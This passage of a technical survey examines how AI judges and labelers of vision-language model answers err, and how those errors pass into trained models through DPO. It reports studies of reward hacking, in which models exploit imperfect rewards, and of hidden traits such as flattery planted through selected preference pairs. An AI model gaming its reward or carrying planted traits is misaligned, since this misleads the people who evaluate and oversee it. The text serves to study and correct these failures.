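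Length accounts for only part of the bias. When the two answers were about equally long, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and LLaVA-1.6-34B's from 60.2 to 36.7. Matching answers for length, as RLAIF-V does, would therefore not remove the bias if the labeler graded whole answers. RLAIF-V's labeler, LLaVA-1.6-34B (also called LLaVA-NeXT), checked single claims instead, and its agreement with humans was much higher than when it graded whole answers. The benchmarks described here all test comparisons of whole answers, so a model that scores low on them may still be good at checking single claims.

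### Making the judge check before it chooses

As a remedy, Zou and colleagues had the judge, GPT-4o, answer the question itself and then compare both candidate answers with its own. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% where people preferred the plainer answer but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% where they preferred the fuller one, and overall accuracy dropped slightly. The judge now rejected true details because its own answer hadn't included them.

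Their method, BIRCH, avoids this by building the reference from the two answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes claims that the image doesn't support. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" because the picture doesn't show the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

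The anchor now confirms or corrects every detail in either answer, so the judge can penalize errors without also penalizing extra detail. The table shows the effect on GPT-4o.

| Method | All pairs | Fuller answer preferred | Plainer answer preferred | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
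| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Models with better vision generally gained more, as one would expect when the judge has to correct errors. BIRCH roughly doubles the time per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was wrong on more than half of the pairs in which people preferred the plainer answer. Zou and colleagues also hand-corrected mistakes they found in the human labels, so the scores aren't directly comparable with results on the original benchmarks.

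MJ1 builds a similar check into a trained judge. Kumar and colleagues note that a model pays less attention to the image as it writes more text. A judge that reasons at length before scoring may therefore decide mostly from the text. MJ1 first describes the images, then lists the claims in each answer and checks every claim against its description. It then compares the answers on criteria such as accuracy and completeness and scores each from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed.

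This resembles claim-by-claim labelling, but MJ1 checks claims against notes it has already written, while RLAIF-V's labeler received the image again with each question. A detail missing from MJ1's notes is hard to verify, and an error in them can make a false claim look true.

Kumar and colleagues trained MJ1 from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They first trained it to imitate worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the right answer, being consistent and, to a small degree, keeping to the format. To test consistency, they swapped the two answers and the notes about them, then had the model redo only its evaluation and scores. The model earned the reward if it still preferred the same answer. It chose the first answer about twice as often as the second before they added this reward, and about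 equally often afterwards.

MJ1 scores 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 58.5% for its base model. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is small enough to be due to chance and comes entirely from generated and edited images. On the reasoning task, MJ1 is three points behind Gemini 3 Pro.

It is also unclear how much the structured check contributes. With the untrained base model, the check raised accuracy from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs (about eight pairs) and from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 pairs of edited images. Most of MJ1's improvement must therefore come from training, but no version trained without the check is available for comparison. The 20,000 training examples for reasoning come from RLAIF-V, so one of the best open judges of early 2026 was trained partly on AI feedback from a 2024 model.

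### Images that should make no difference

A judge can also react to an image it should ignore. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, tested thirteen vision-language models on 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket". The models had to choose one of four labels for how literal or figurative the phrase was in its sentence. Each model saw every sentence without an image, with an image of the correct meaning, and with an image of the wrong one. The main instructions were to ignore the image.

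Adding an image of the correct meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one of the wrong meaning changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed only 11.6%. GPT-5.2 was among the steadier models, and either image changed about 10% of its labels.

Only 37% of the labels that differed between the two images moved towards the meaning the image showed, although Omar and colleagues had expected the images to pull labels that way. Agreement with the human majority stayed almost the same, at 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the matching one and 54.7% with the misleading one. The models made about as many mistakes with an image as without one, but the mistakes were different.

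When the image reliance score shows a one-point change in accuracy, more than one verdict in a hundred may have changed, because removing the image can make many correct verdicts wrong and nearly as many wrong ones correct. In tests by Zou and colleagues, informativeness bias was up to 18.6 points larger without the image, so the judges used the image to some extent.

Labelling sentences is a different task from judging answers about images, and the study does not report how much an irrelevant picture would sway people. Still, its results suggest that part of a judge's unreliability behaves like random noise, unlike the consistent preference for fuller answers.

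### Does a judge that misses an edit ignore the image?

Another way to test whether a judge uses the image is to edit the image so that a false statement about it becomes true. Suppose a chart shows a bar at 40 and an explanation says 60. If an editor raises the bar to 60, a judge that reads the chart should change its verdict on the explanation from wrong to right. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may not have used the image, but this result alone doesn't prove it.

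In October 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban argued that this conclusion doesn't follow. The judge may have read the original chart correctly and missed the change, or noticed it and still relied on what it expected to see. They therefore use two scores. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) measures how often the verdict follows the edit:

$$\mathrm{VGS} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

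The correction $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is the share of verdicts that change when the image file is reprocessed without altering its content. Without this correction, a judge whose verdicts vary at random would appear to respond to the image's content.

The other score, grounded-error detection (GEDR), uses only the original image. It is the share of cases in which the judge rates a correct explanation above a copy with one false visual detail. In the example, the judge would have to prefer the explanation that gives the bar's value as 40. A judge that ignores the image would succeed at most half of the time, because both explanations read equally well.

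Khanbayov and Kurban then assume that the verdict depends on the image only through whether the judge's reading of the relevant detail matches the explanation. Under this and some further assumptions, GEDR equals the share of details it reads correctly in the original image, $\pi_1$, and the rate of changed verdicts equals the share it reads correctly after the edit, $\pi_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of edits the judge misses although it could read the original:

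$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = \mathrm{GEDR} - \mathrm{VGS} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

GPT-4o has an average GEDR of 0.65 and an average VGS of 0.43. Unstable verdicts account for 0.09 of the 0.22 difference, and missed edits account for the other 0.13. If editing doesn't make a detail easier to read, VGS may understate but can't overstate how well a judge reads ordinary images.

The study tested nine judges on charts, visual illusions and similar material, and diagrams from maths and science questions. The table gives averages over four datasets, two of which have only 16 and 22 examples.

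| Judge | Follows the edit (VGS) | Detects the error in the original (GEDR) | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 11B | -0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
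| VisualPRM, 8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

GEDR was at least as high as VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, including all 18 on the two larger datasets. The typical judge on those two datasets followed only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. In six combinations, VGS was below 0.20 although GEDR was above 0.50, so an auditor using only VGS would have wrongly concluded that the judge was blind to the image. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every error in the original science diagrams but followed none of the edits.

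On the science questions, an edit sometimes changed the judge's score without moving it across the threshold that determines the verdict, so the judge may have detected edits that VGS counted as missed. Under either interpretation, the judge relied at least partly on the image.

Some of the evidence also doesn't fully support the argument. Making the edits to charts larger had no clear effect for three of four judges, although it should have helped if judges miss edits because the changes are hard to see. A judge that can't see the image is limited to a GEDR of one half only if both explanations are equally plausible as text. When Khanbayov and Kurban ran open judges without images, the highest rate they observed was 0.64, about the average GEDR of five judges in the table. None of the rates differed reliably from one half, but the samples were so small that a GEDR slightly above one half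 is weak evidence that a judge uses the image.

The audit only partly answers the work on informativeness bias, which removed images rather than editing them. Khanbayov and Kurban object to removal for a different reason. In their tests, the four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blanked, but only 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated one. The stronger reaction to a missing image shows sensitivity to whether an image is present, not to what it contains. Neither objection explains why GPT-4o does so much worse when the fuller answer is the wrong one.

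Neither VGS nor GEDR predicted how often a judge selects a bad answer, which is what matters for AI feedback. When eight of the judges had to pick the best of several answers about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of choosing an answer that contradicted the image (11%), although it ranks second-lowest on both scores. The rate was 42% for VisualPRM, which has the second-highest scores, and 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision.

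## Does the trained model inherit its labeler's errors?

If a labeler gets one pair in five wrong, the model trained on its labels can be wrong less or more often than that, depending on whether the labeling errors are random or consistently favour the same kind of answer.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$. A labeler chooses as people do, except that it flips the label with probability $e$, whatever the two answers contain. Answer A then wins with probability

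$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Suppose the true preference for response A over response B is 80%. If the labeler flips 20% of its labels at random, 68% of the labels will favor A. A's margin above an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, but A stays ahead at any flip rate below 50%.

More labeled pairs can make up for the loss. The lead shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, so detecting it as reliably takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

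For the same reason, a student can surpass a noisy labeler. If 1,000 pairs each contrast a right colour with a wrong one, and the labeler gets 20% of them wrong, about 800 labels still favour the right colour. The 200 wrong labels concern unrelated pictures and share no pattern, so the easiest rule to learn from the whole set is to name the colour in the image. A model that learns this rule can be right far more than 80% of the time. A model could also memorise the wrong labels, which becomes more likely with repeated passes over the same pairs. This averaging may partly explain why the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model hallucinated less than its labeler.

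The flip rate is rarely the same for all pairs, and the argument fails for pairs where the rate exceeds 50%. On VL-RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL chose the right answer in only 22% of the hallucination pairs. If the rest were valid choices of the wrong answer, $e$ is 78% and the factor $1-2e$ is negative, so training on those labels would teach a model to prefer the hallucination. The pairs in that benchmark are unusually hard, but a labeler that does well on average can still have a flip rate above 50% for one kind of object.

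### How DPO amplifies a small bias

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the AI labeler's preference probabilities and people's "bias". Even a few points of bias can have a large effect on the trained model.

Suppose people are evenly split between two descriptions of a room. One is livelier but mentions a lamp that isn't there, and the other is accurate but dull. The labeler picks the flawed one, $y_f$, over the other, $y_o$, 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds of being preferred. For people it is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and for the labeler it is

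$$r(y_f) - r(y_o) = \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.2$$

At the optimum of DPO, each answer's probability is its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to a constant that both answers share. Dividing one probability by the other removes the constant:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_f \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_o \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_o \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\beta}\right)$$

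With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yu and colleagues used for RLAIF-V, the last factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the flawed one 88% of the time after training, although the labeler chose it only 55% of the time. Human labels would have left the odds unchanged. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 1.5 and the flawed answer's share is 60%.

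Collecting more labels doesn't help, since they only give a more precise estimate of the 55%. Repeating the cycle can make the error worse. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, as calibrated self-rewarding does, a second round with the same bias multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, for a combined factor of about 55.

Correct preferences grow in the same way. An answer that wins 68% of the labels gains a factor of about 1,900 at $\beta = 0.1$, which would far outweigh the labeler's bias toward lamps. A small bias therefore matters most when the answers differ little in other ways.

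Real training usually falls well short of these figures. The formula assumes unlimited pairs, training until nothing more can be gained, and a model that can adjust each answer's probability separately. In practice, researchers make a few passes over the data with small steps, and changing the weights to favour one answer also affects thousands of others. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO left the probabilities of heavily corrected answers almost unchanged.

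Training can also overshoot the optimum. A labeler may give the same verdict every time it sees a particular pair, and the 55% may emerge only across many pairs. Xia and colleagues note that when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO can overfit, and the penalty that should keep the model close to its reference loses its effect. The factor of 7.4 therefore shows how strongly the optimum magnifies a bias, but it doesn't predict the result of a particular training run.

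### Shared blind spots

When a model labels its own outputs, it can misread an image in the same way when describing it and when judging the descriptions. Suppose it mistakes a rolled-up blanket on a sofa for a cat. If all its descriptions mention a cat, the labeler accepts the claim in each one, so the error doesn't affect which description it prefers, and training doesn't correct it. If some descriptions correctly mention a blanket, the labeler prefers the ones that mention a cat, and training makes the error more frequent.

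Self-labeling can still remove claims that the model denies when asked about them directly, such as LLaVA's claim about a clock. OmniLMM hallucinated less after training on its own labels, but its overall hallucination rates don't show how many of the remaining hallucinations it would approve as a labeler.

A labeler with different training data should share fewer of the trained model's errors. LLaVA-1.5 improved more with LLaVA-NeXT's labels than with its own, but LLaVA-NeXT is also a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of different training data.

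Models from many developers share some errors. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) tested vision-language models on visual illusions, including images altered so that the illusion no longer held. Every model strongly tended to answer that the illusion still held in the altered images. The paper's preferred explanation is that the training data are imbalanced, since pictures that resemble a known illusion nearly always show a real one. A second labeler from another company would probably make the same mistake.

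A tool that measures the lengths of two lines in pixels doesn't depend on what such pictures usually show, but tools have their own weaknesses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that when the reward depends on how well a predicted box overlaps the correct one, a model can raise its score by drawing larger boxes.

### Direct tests

Vision-language models can pick up crude biases from preference labels. In the Silkie experiment where the labels always preferred GPT-4V's answer, the student copied GPT-4V's detailed style. But no experiment so far seems to have traced a labeler's visual errors, such as confusing blankets with cats, through preference labels into a trained model.

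The closest tests use text only and study subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as student and one as judge. The student wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. They then calculated how much more probable each continuation was for the judge when the judge was instructed that it loves cats than when it was given a neutral instruction. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

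They then trained the student on these pairs with DPO and asked it 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal. It gave "cat" a higher probability than a control model did on 80% of the questions. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers before training, the figure was 2%. For a judge with a preference for lions, the figures were 96% and 4%. The effect was weak or absent for pandas, at 44% and 28%.

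The abstract's claim that the effect grows over repeated rounds was true only when the student learned by imitating the preferred answers. With DPO, the difference between normal and swapped training shrank in the second round, by 38% for cats and 28% for lions.

This design makes transfer easier than it would be in practice, because subtracting the neutral score isolates the bias from everything else that affects the judge's score. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge to choose between two lists, as an ordinary labeler would, the same instruction produced no transfer in the expected direction. A judge that had itself been trained to favor the animal passed on the preference in some cases but not others.

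*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) did not alter the judge's score. Two small students, from the Llama and Qwen families, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, eight lists to a group. Each list's reward was the probability that a judge with a favourite animal assigned to it, and training favoured lists that scored above their group's average. The animal preference accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on training, but the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. Removing only the part of the reward that differed between judges eliminated the effect.

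The shifts were small. Kim and Choi illustrate their size with an example in which one animal's name became about 7% more likely relative to another's. In several of the 17 settings, the student's actual choices hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, which supports choosing a labeler unlike the student.

Using a labeler from a different model family than the student doesn't always prevent the student from inheriting its traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO training on preference pairs selected for a hidden trait, such as flattery, gave that trait to several different student models. An ordinary labeler doesn't select pairs for that purpose, so the finding is more relevant to sabotage than to accidental error.

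Two experiments with images show that vision-language models can also pick up hidden preferences, though neither used preference labels. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained a teacher model to choose pictures of one animal. The teacher then counted coloured shapes and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Student models that imitated these numbers later chose the teacher's animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher.

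*Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) came closer to labeling, because the biased models only made choices. For each of 8,000 photographs, models trained to prefer owls picked one of eight nearly identical versions, which differed slightly in cropping, colour or compression. The human-written captions stayed the same. A fresh copy of the same base model then learned to caption the chosen images. After this training, Qwen3-VL named the owl in 39.1% of its answers when asked for a favourite among eight animals, compared with 28.6% after training on a neutral model's choices. In three other models the increase was only 0.5 to 1.3 points, or two to five answers out of 384.

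A preference for owls is not a visual error, and it has to reach the student through data unrelated to owls. A labeler that mistakes blankets for cats would put its error directly into the training data by preferring false descriptions in pairs about blankets and cats. Such errors should therefore pass to the student more easily than hidden preferences do, but how much more easily has not been measured.

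An experiment could settle this by planting a known error in a labeler:

1. A vision-language model samples pairs of answers about a large set of images, some of which contain rolled-up blankets.
2. One labeler judges the pairs normally. A second labeler, fine-tuned to take blankets for cats, judges the same pairs. A third set of labels comes from the first labeler, with as many random flips as the second labeler has wrong labels.
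3. Three copies of the model train on the three sets with the same loss, and the researchers repeat each run several times.
4. People check the copies' descriptions of new images for false cats and, separately, for other errors.

If models inherit their labelers' errors, false cats should increase only in the second copy, while random flips should slightly lower the third copy's overall accuracy. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with reasonable reliability would take about 700 test images per model. Repeating the experiment with the trained model as its own labeler, and with labelers from other families, would show how much an independent labeler helps.

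### When the evaluator shares the bias

Inherited errors can remain hidden if the model that scores a benchmark makes the same mistakes as the labeler. Suppose training raises the share of descriptions that mention a nonexistent lamp from 10% to 20%, and lowers the share with other errors from 30% to 20%. If no description contains both kinds of error, 40% are faulty before and after training. A scoring model that misses the lamp errors would count only the others, so the measured error rate would fall from 30% to 20%.

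*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a related effect with text-only models. Preference leakage means a judge overrates a student because the student learned from a model related to the judge. The judge and the model that taught the student may be the same model, one may derive from the other, or they may belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of two smaller models learned to imitate each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other. If $\mathrm{WR}(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, the leakage for model $i$ is the amount by which its own verdict exceeds the average of the two judges' verdicts:

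$$L_i = \frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i) - \mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}{\mathrm{AVG}(i,j)}, \qquad \mathrm{AVG}(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{WR}(i,i) + \mathrm{WR}(i,j)}{2}$$

The preference leakage score is the mean of $L_i$ and $L_j$. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, it averaged 27.9% over two benchmarks. If the two students were equally good, this would mean that each judge gave its own student about 64% of the wins. For GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, the score was close to zero (-0.1% and 1.7% for the two student models), so leakage does not always occur. The students had imitated whole answers, which carry far more of a model's style than preference labels do, so training on labels alone would probably cause less leakage.

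A judge's preference for its own answers is the simplest case. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve vision-language models each captioned 4,500 images and scored all the captions. Because a model's own captions may deserve high scores, the study compared the scores each model gave its own captions with those the other eleven gave them, after adjusting for how strict each judge was. All twelve favoured their own captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own caption far higher than the other judges did, although the caption contained a hallucination.

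The adjusted scores are in standard deviations, so they don't show the size of the favouritism in points. Koyama and colleagues also found that models in some families favour each other's captions, and suggest that reused components and overlapping training data are the cause. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, favoured captions from other LLaVA models. A benchmark judge from the labeler's family may therefore be a poor check even if it is a different model.

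Self-preference isn't universal: *CAREBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark on child safety, found no strong pattern of it among leading models. Some earlier reports may also have overstated it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that comparing a judge's scores for its own answers and for others' doesn't separate favouritism from real differences in quality.

The risk that a benchmark's judge shares the labeler's errors is greatest when the benchmark depends on a model's reading of the image. AMBER, Object HalBench and MHumanEval rely on human annotations or raters instead, so shared errors alone can't explain RLAIF-V's improvements on them.

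### Optimising too hard for an imperfect reward

A model can also make errors that its labeler rarely saw while labeling, because training steers it towards errors the reward doesn't penalise. This is called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it with text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised answers for a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

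In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with images. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The other also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The reference judge, a much larger Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, rated answers from 0 to 10 and identified those that exploited the reward.

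| Reward | Model size | Answers that exploit the reward | Change in the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 2B | 42.6% | -0.98 |
| Form only | 32B | 18.3% | -0.64 |
| Form and reference keywords | 2B | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| Form and reference keywords | 32B | 11.9% | +0.22 |

With the form-only reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's reward rose throughout training while the judge's rating fell. Larger models exploited the reward less, but even the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse answers after training in 54.9% of cases. The failures were often concentrated among the answers whose reward had increased, which suggests that training caused them. The smallest model's exploitation rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% on questions near the line between safe and risky.

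These rewards were simple rules, so the study shows that an imperfect reward can cause such failures but doesn't measure how often AI labelers cause them. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence slightly increased exploitation in the smallest model, to 27.7%. Yao and colleagues report that exploitation fell in a separate test on charts when a vision-language model checked the evidence. But the same model was also the study's reference judge, so training could reward answers that reflected its errors about charts, and the evaluation would not count them as exploitation.

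DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a model less chance to find such gaps, since the model generates no new answers during training. Repeated rounds restore some of that chance because in each round the model can produce errors that the labeler has never judged, and the labeler may approve them.

### What can reduce inheritance

Combining labelers works well against independent errors but poorly against shared ones. Suppose three labelers are each wrong on 20% of pairs. A shared weakness makes all three wrong on the same 10% of pairs, and their other errors are independent. The table shows the results of two ways of combining them.

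| Rule | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them | Wrong labels due to the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 100% | 20.0% | 50% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 13.1% | 76% |
| All three agree | 73% | 13.8% | 99% |

Both rules reduce the number of wrong labels, but a larger share of the remaining errors are in the same direction. The choice of labelers therefore matters more than their number. Koyama and colleagues combined several vision-language judges with fitted weights and report that this reduced bias towards particular models without making the scores worse. In *CAREBench*, weighting the judges instead of taking a plain average raised agreement with people only slightly, from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.55.

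Filtering by confidence has a similar limit. A researcher using RLAIF-V's labels could discard claims for which "yes" and "no" were almost equally probable, which would remove many random errors. But the filter would keep a label that was confidently wrong, such as a "yes" for a cat that isn't in the image. Lin and colleagues used a stricter filter that also required a judge's verdict to match a ranking built in advance. A misreading by the judge therefore can't overturn the ranking, but a wrong ranking still passes when the judge makes the same error.

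Checking each claim separately should largely remove a different bias, the informativeness bias that Zou and colleagues measured, because a labeler that judges one fact at a time can't reward an answer for its length, style or amount of detail. Misreadings of the image remain, because the labeler still has to decide whether there is a cat on the sofa.

A higher $\beta$ or fewer rounds would limit how far any bias can grow, but the model would also learn less from the correct labels. Mixing in a few human labels reduces the bias only slightly by itself. If a tenth of the labels in the lamp example came from people, the flawed answer would win 54.5% of the time instead of 55%, and the factor at the optimum would fall only from 7.4 to 6.1. Xia and colleagues instead use human labels to estimate the AI labeler's bias and subtract it.

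Human evaluation can reveal an inherited error that every model in the process misses. Raters would have to record what each false claim is about, as well as count hallucinations before and after training, because a fall in other errors can hide a rise in the inherited one. Researchers could then have the labeler judge the same false claims. If it approves a growing share of them from round to round, its labels can correct a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

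## What are human labels still needed for?

A few human labels can show how far an AI labeler's preferences differ from people's, and researchers can then subtract the difference. Suppose an AI labeler compares the answers of two models, A and B, on 10,000 questions and prefers A's answer in 70% of the pairs. People also label 200 of these pairs and prefer A's answer in 64% of them, while the AI labeler prefers it in 72% of the same 200. The AI labeler overrates A by 8 points, so the corrected estimate of how often people would prefer A's answer is 70 − 8 = 62%.

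### How far 200 human labels go

This technique is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general version:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}} g_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} \big(z_j - \lambda\, g_j\big)$$

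Here $g_j$ is 1 if the AI labeler prefers A in pair $j$ and 0 otherwise, $z_j$ is the same for people, and $U$ and $L$ are the numbers of pairs in the two sums. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the AI labels count. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 62%, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is 64%, the figure from the human labels alone. For any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is unbiased, even if the AI labeler is biased.

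The human labels alone also give an unbiased estimate, so the only reason to add AI labels is to make the estimate more precise. The gain in precision depends on how often the AI labeler agrees with people. The table shows the 95% margin of error in this example, with $\lambda$ at its best value in the last column.

| Pairs on which labeler and people agree | 200 human labels alone | Correction with $\lambda = 1$ | Correction with best $\lambda$ |
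|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±6.7 points | ±4.3 | ±4.2 |
| 76% | ±6.7 points | ±6.8 | ±5.9 |
| 60% | ±6.7 points | ±8.7 | ±6.6 |

In the check by Li and colleagues, people agreed with GPT-4V on 76% of VLFeedback's pairs. At that rate, the simple correction is no more precise than using the human labels alone. With the best $\lambda$, the 200 human labels give the same precision as about 250 would alone, or about 500 if agreement is 90%. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes how to choose $\lambda$ from the data so that the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone.

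*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels a study needs. According to the paper, treating predicted labels as real observations produces too many false positives. In one example, a margin of error of two percentage points would take about 2,200 human labels without an AI labeler, 1,800 with one that agrees with humans 76% of the time, and 970 with one that agrees 90% of the time.

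The correction is right only if the 200 pairs are representative of the 10,000. Suppose the labeler overrates A by 16 points on indoor photographs and not at all on outdoor ones, and that each kind makes up half the pairs. A random sample will show a gap of about 8 points. If annotators label only outdoor photographs, they will find no gap, and the estimate will stay at 70%. Dropping pairs that annotators disagree on, as some benchmark builders do, can distort the correction in the same way.

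The AI labeler must also judge both sets with the same prompt and model version. It must not have learned from the 200 human labels, or it will look more accurate than it is. The correction moves the estimate towards the annotators' preferences, including their mistakes.

The sample doesn't have to be uniform. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes collecting human labels mainly where the model is uncertain and relying on its predictions elsewhere. Such a sample remains valid if every pair has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the estimate weights the pairs accordingly. But this method works best when the model is less confident on the pairs it gets wrong. If it mistakes blankets for cats with high confidence, few of those pairs would receive human labels.

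### Correcting the training loss

An accurate win rate doesn't reveal which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so it can't repair them for training. Xia and colleagues apply the correction to the training loss instead. Their first method, debiased DPO (DDPO), uses $N$ pairs with AI labels $\hat z$ and $n$ pairs that have both an AI label and a human label $z$. With $\ell$ as the DPO loss for one pair, the corrected loss is

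$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

This is the same arithmetic as 70 − (72 − 64). The weight $w_i$ is needed when the human-labelled and AI-labelled answers come from different models. It is the probability of the two answers under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs, divided by their probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled pairs.

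These weights can become extreme for long answers. If one model gives each word of a 100-word answer a 5% higher probability than the other does, the ratio is about 130 for the answer and 17,000 for a pair of such answers. One human label could then outweigh thousands of others. Having people label a random sample of the AI-labelled pairs avoids this, because every weight is then 1.

Xia and colleagues prove that the reward the trained model loses, compared with the best possible model, is at most of the order of

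$$\frac{1}{\beta\,\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right)$$

In this bound, $v$ measures how flexible the model is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the labeler and people disagree, and the last term comes from errors in estimating the weights. More AI labels shrink only the first term. The second depends on the number of human labels, though fewer are needed when the labeler rarely disagrees with people.

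The bound shows how the error scales but not how large it is. It assumes no answer has a probability below $\epsilon$ under the reference model. Even a 50-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 50% has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, so $1/\epsilon$ is enormous for ordinary text.

Their second method, DIPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to the reference model's, and corrects this estimate with human labels. It doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. Its error depends on the product of two errors, one in the labeler's preferences and one in the estimated probabilities of the answers, so it remains accurate if either is small. However, the trained model has to generate new answers throughout training for the labeler to compare.

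The experiments use small text-only models. In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the correct labels to imitate an AI labeler, then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a weak model supplied the AI labels and a stronger one replaced human labelers; the two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table shows the trained models' win rates. For summaries and dialogue, these are from the more predictable of two sampling settings.

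| Task and source of labeling errors | Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO with all labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

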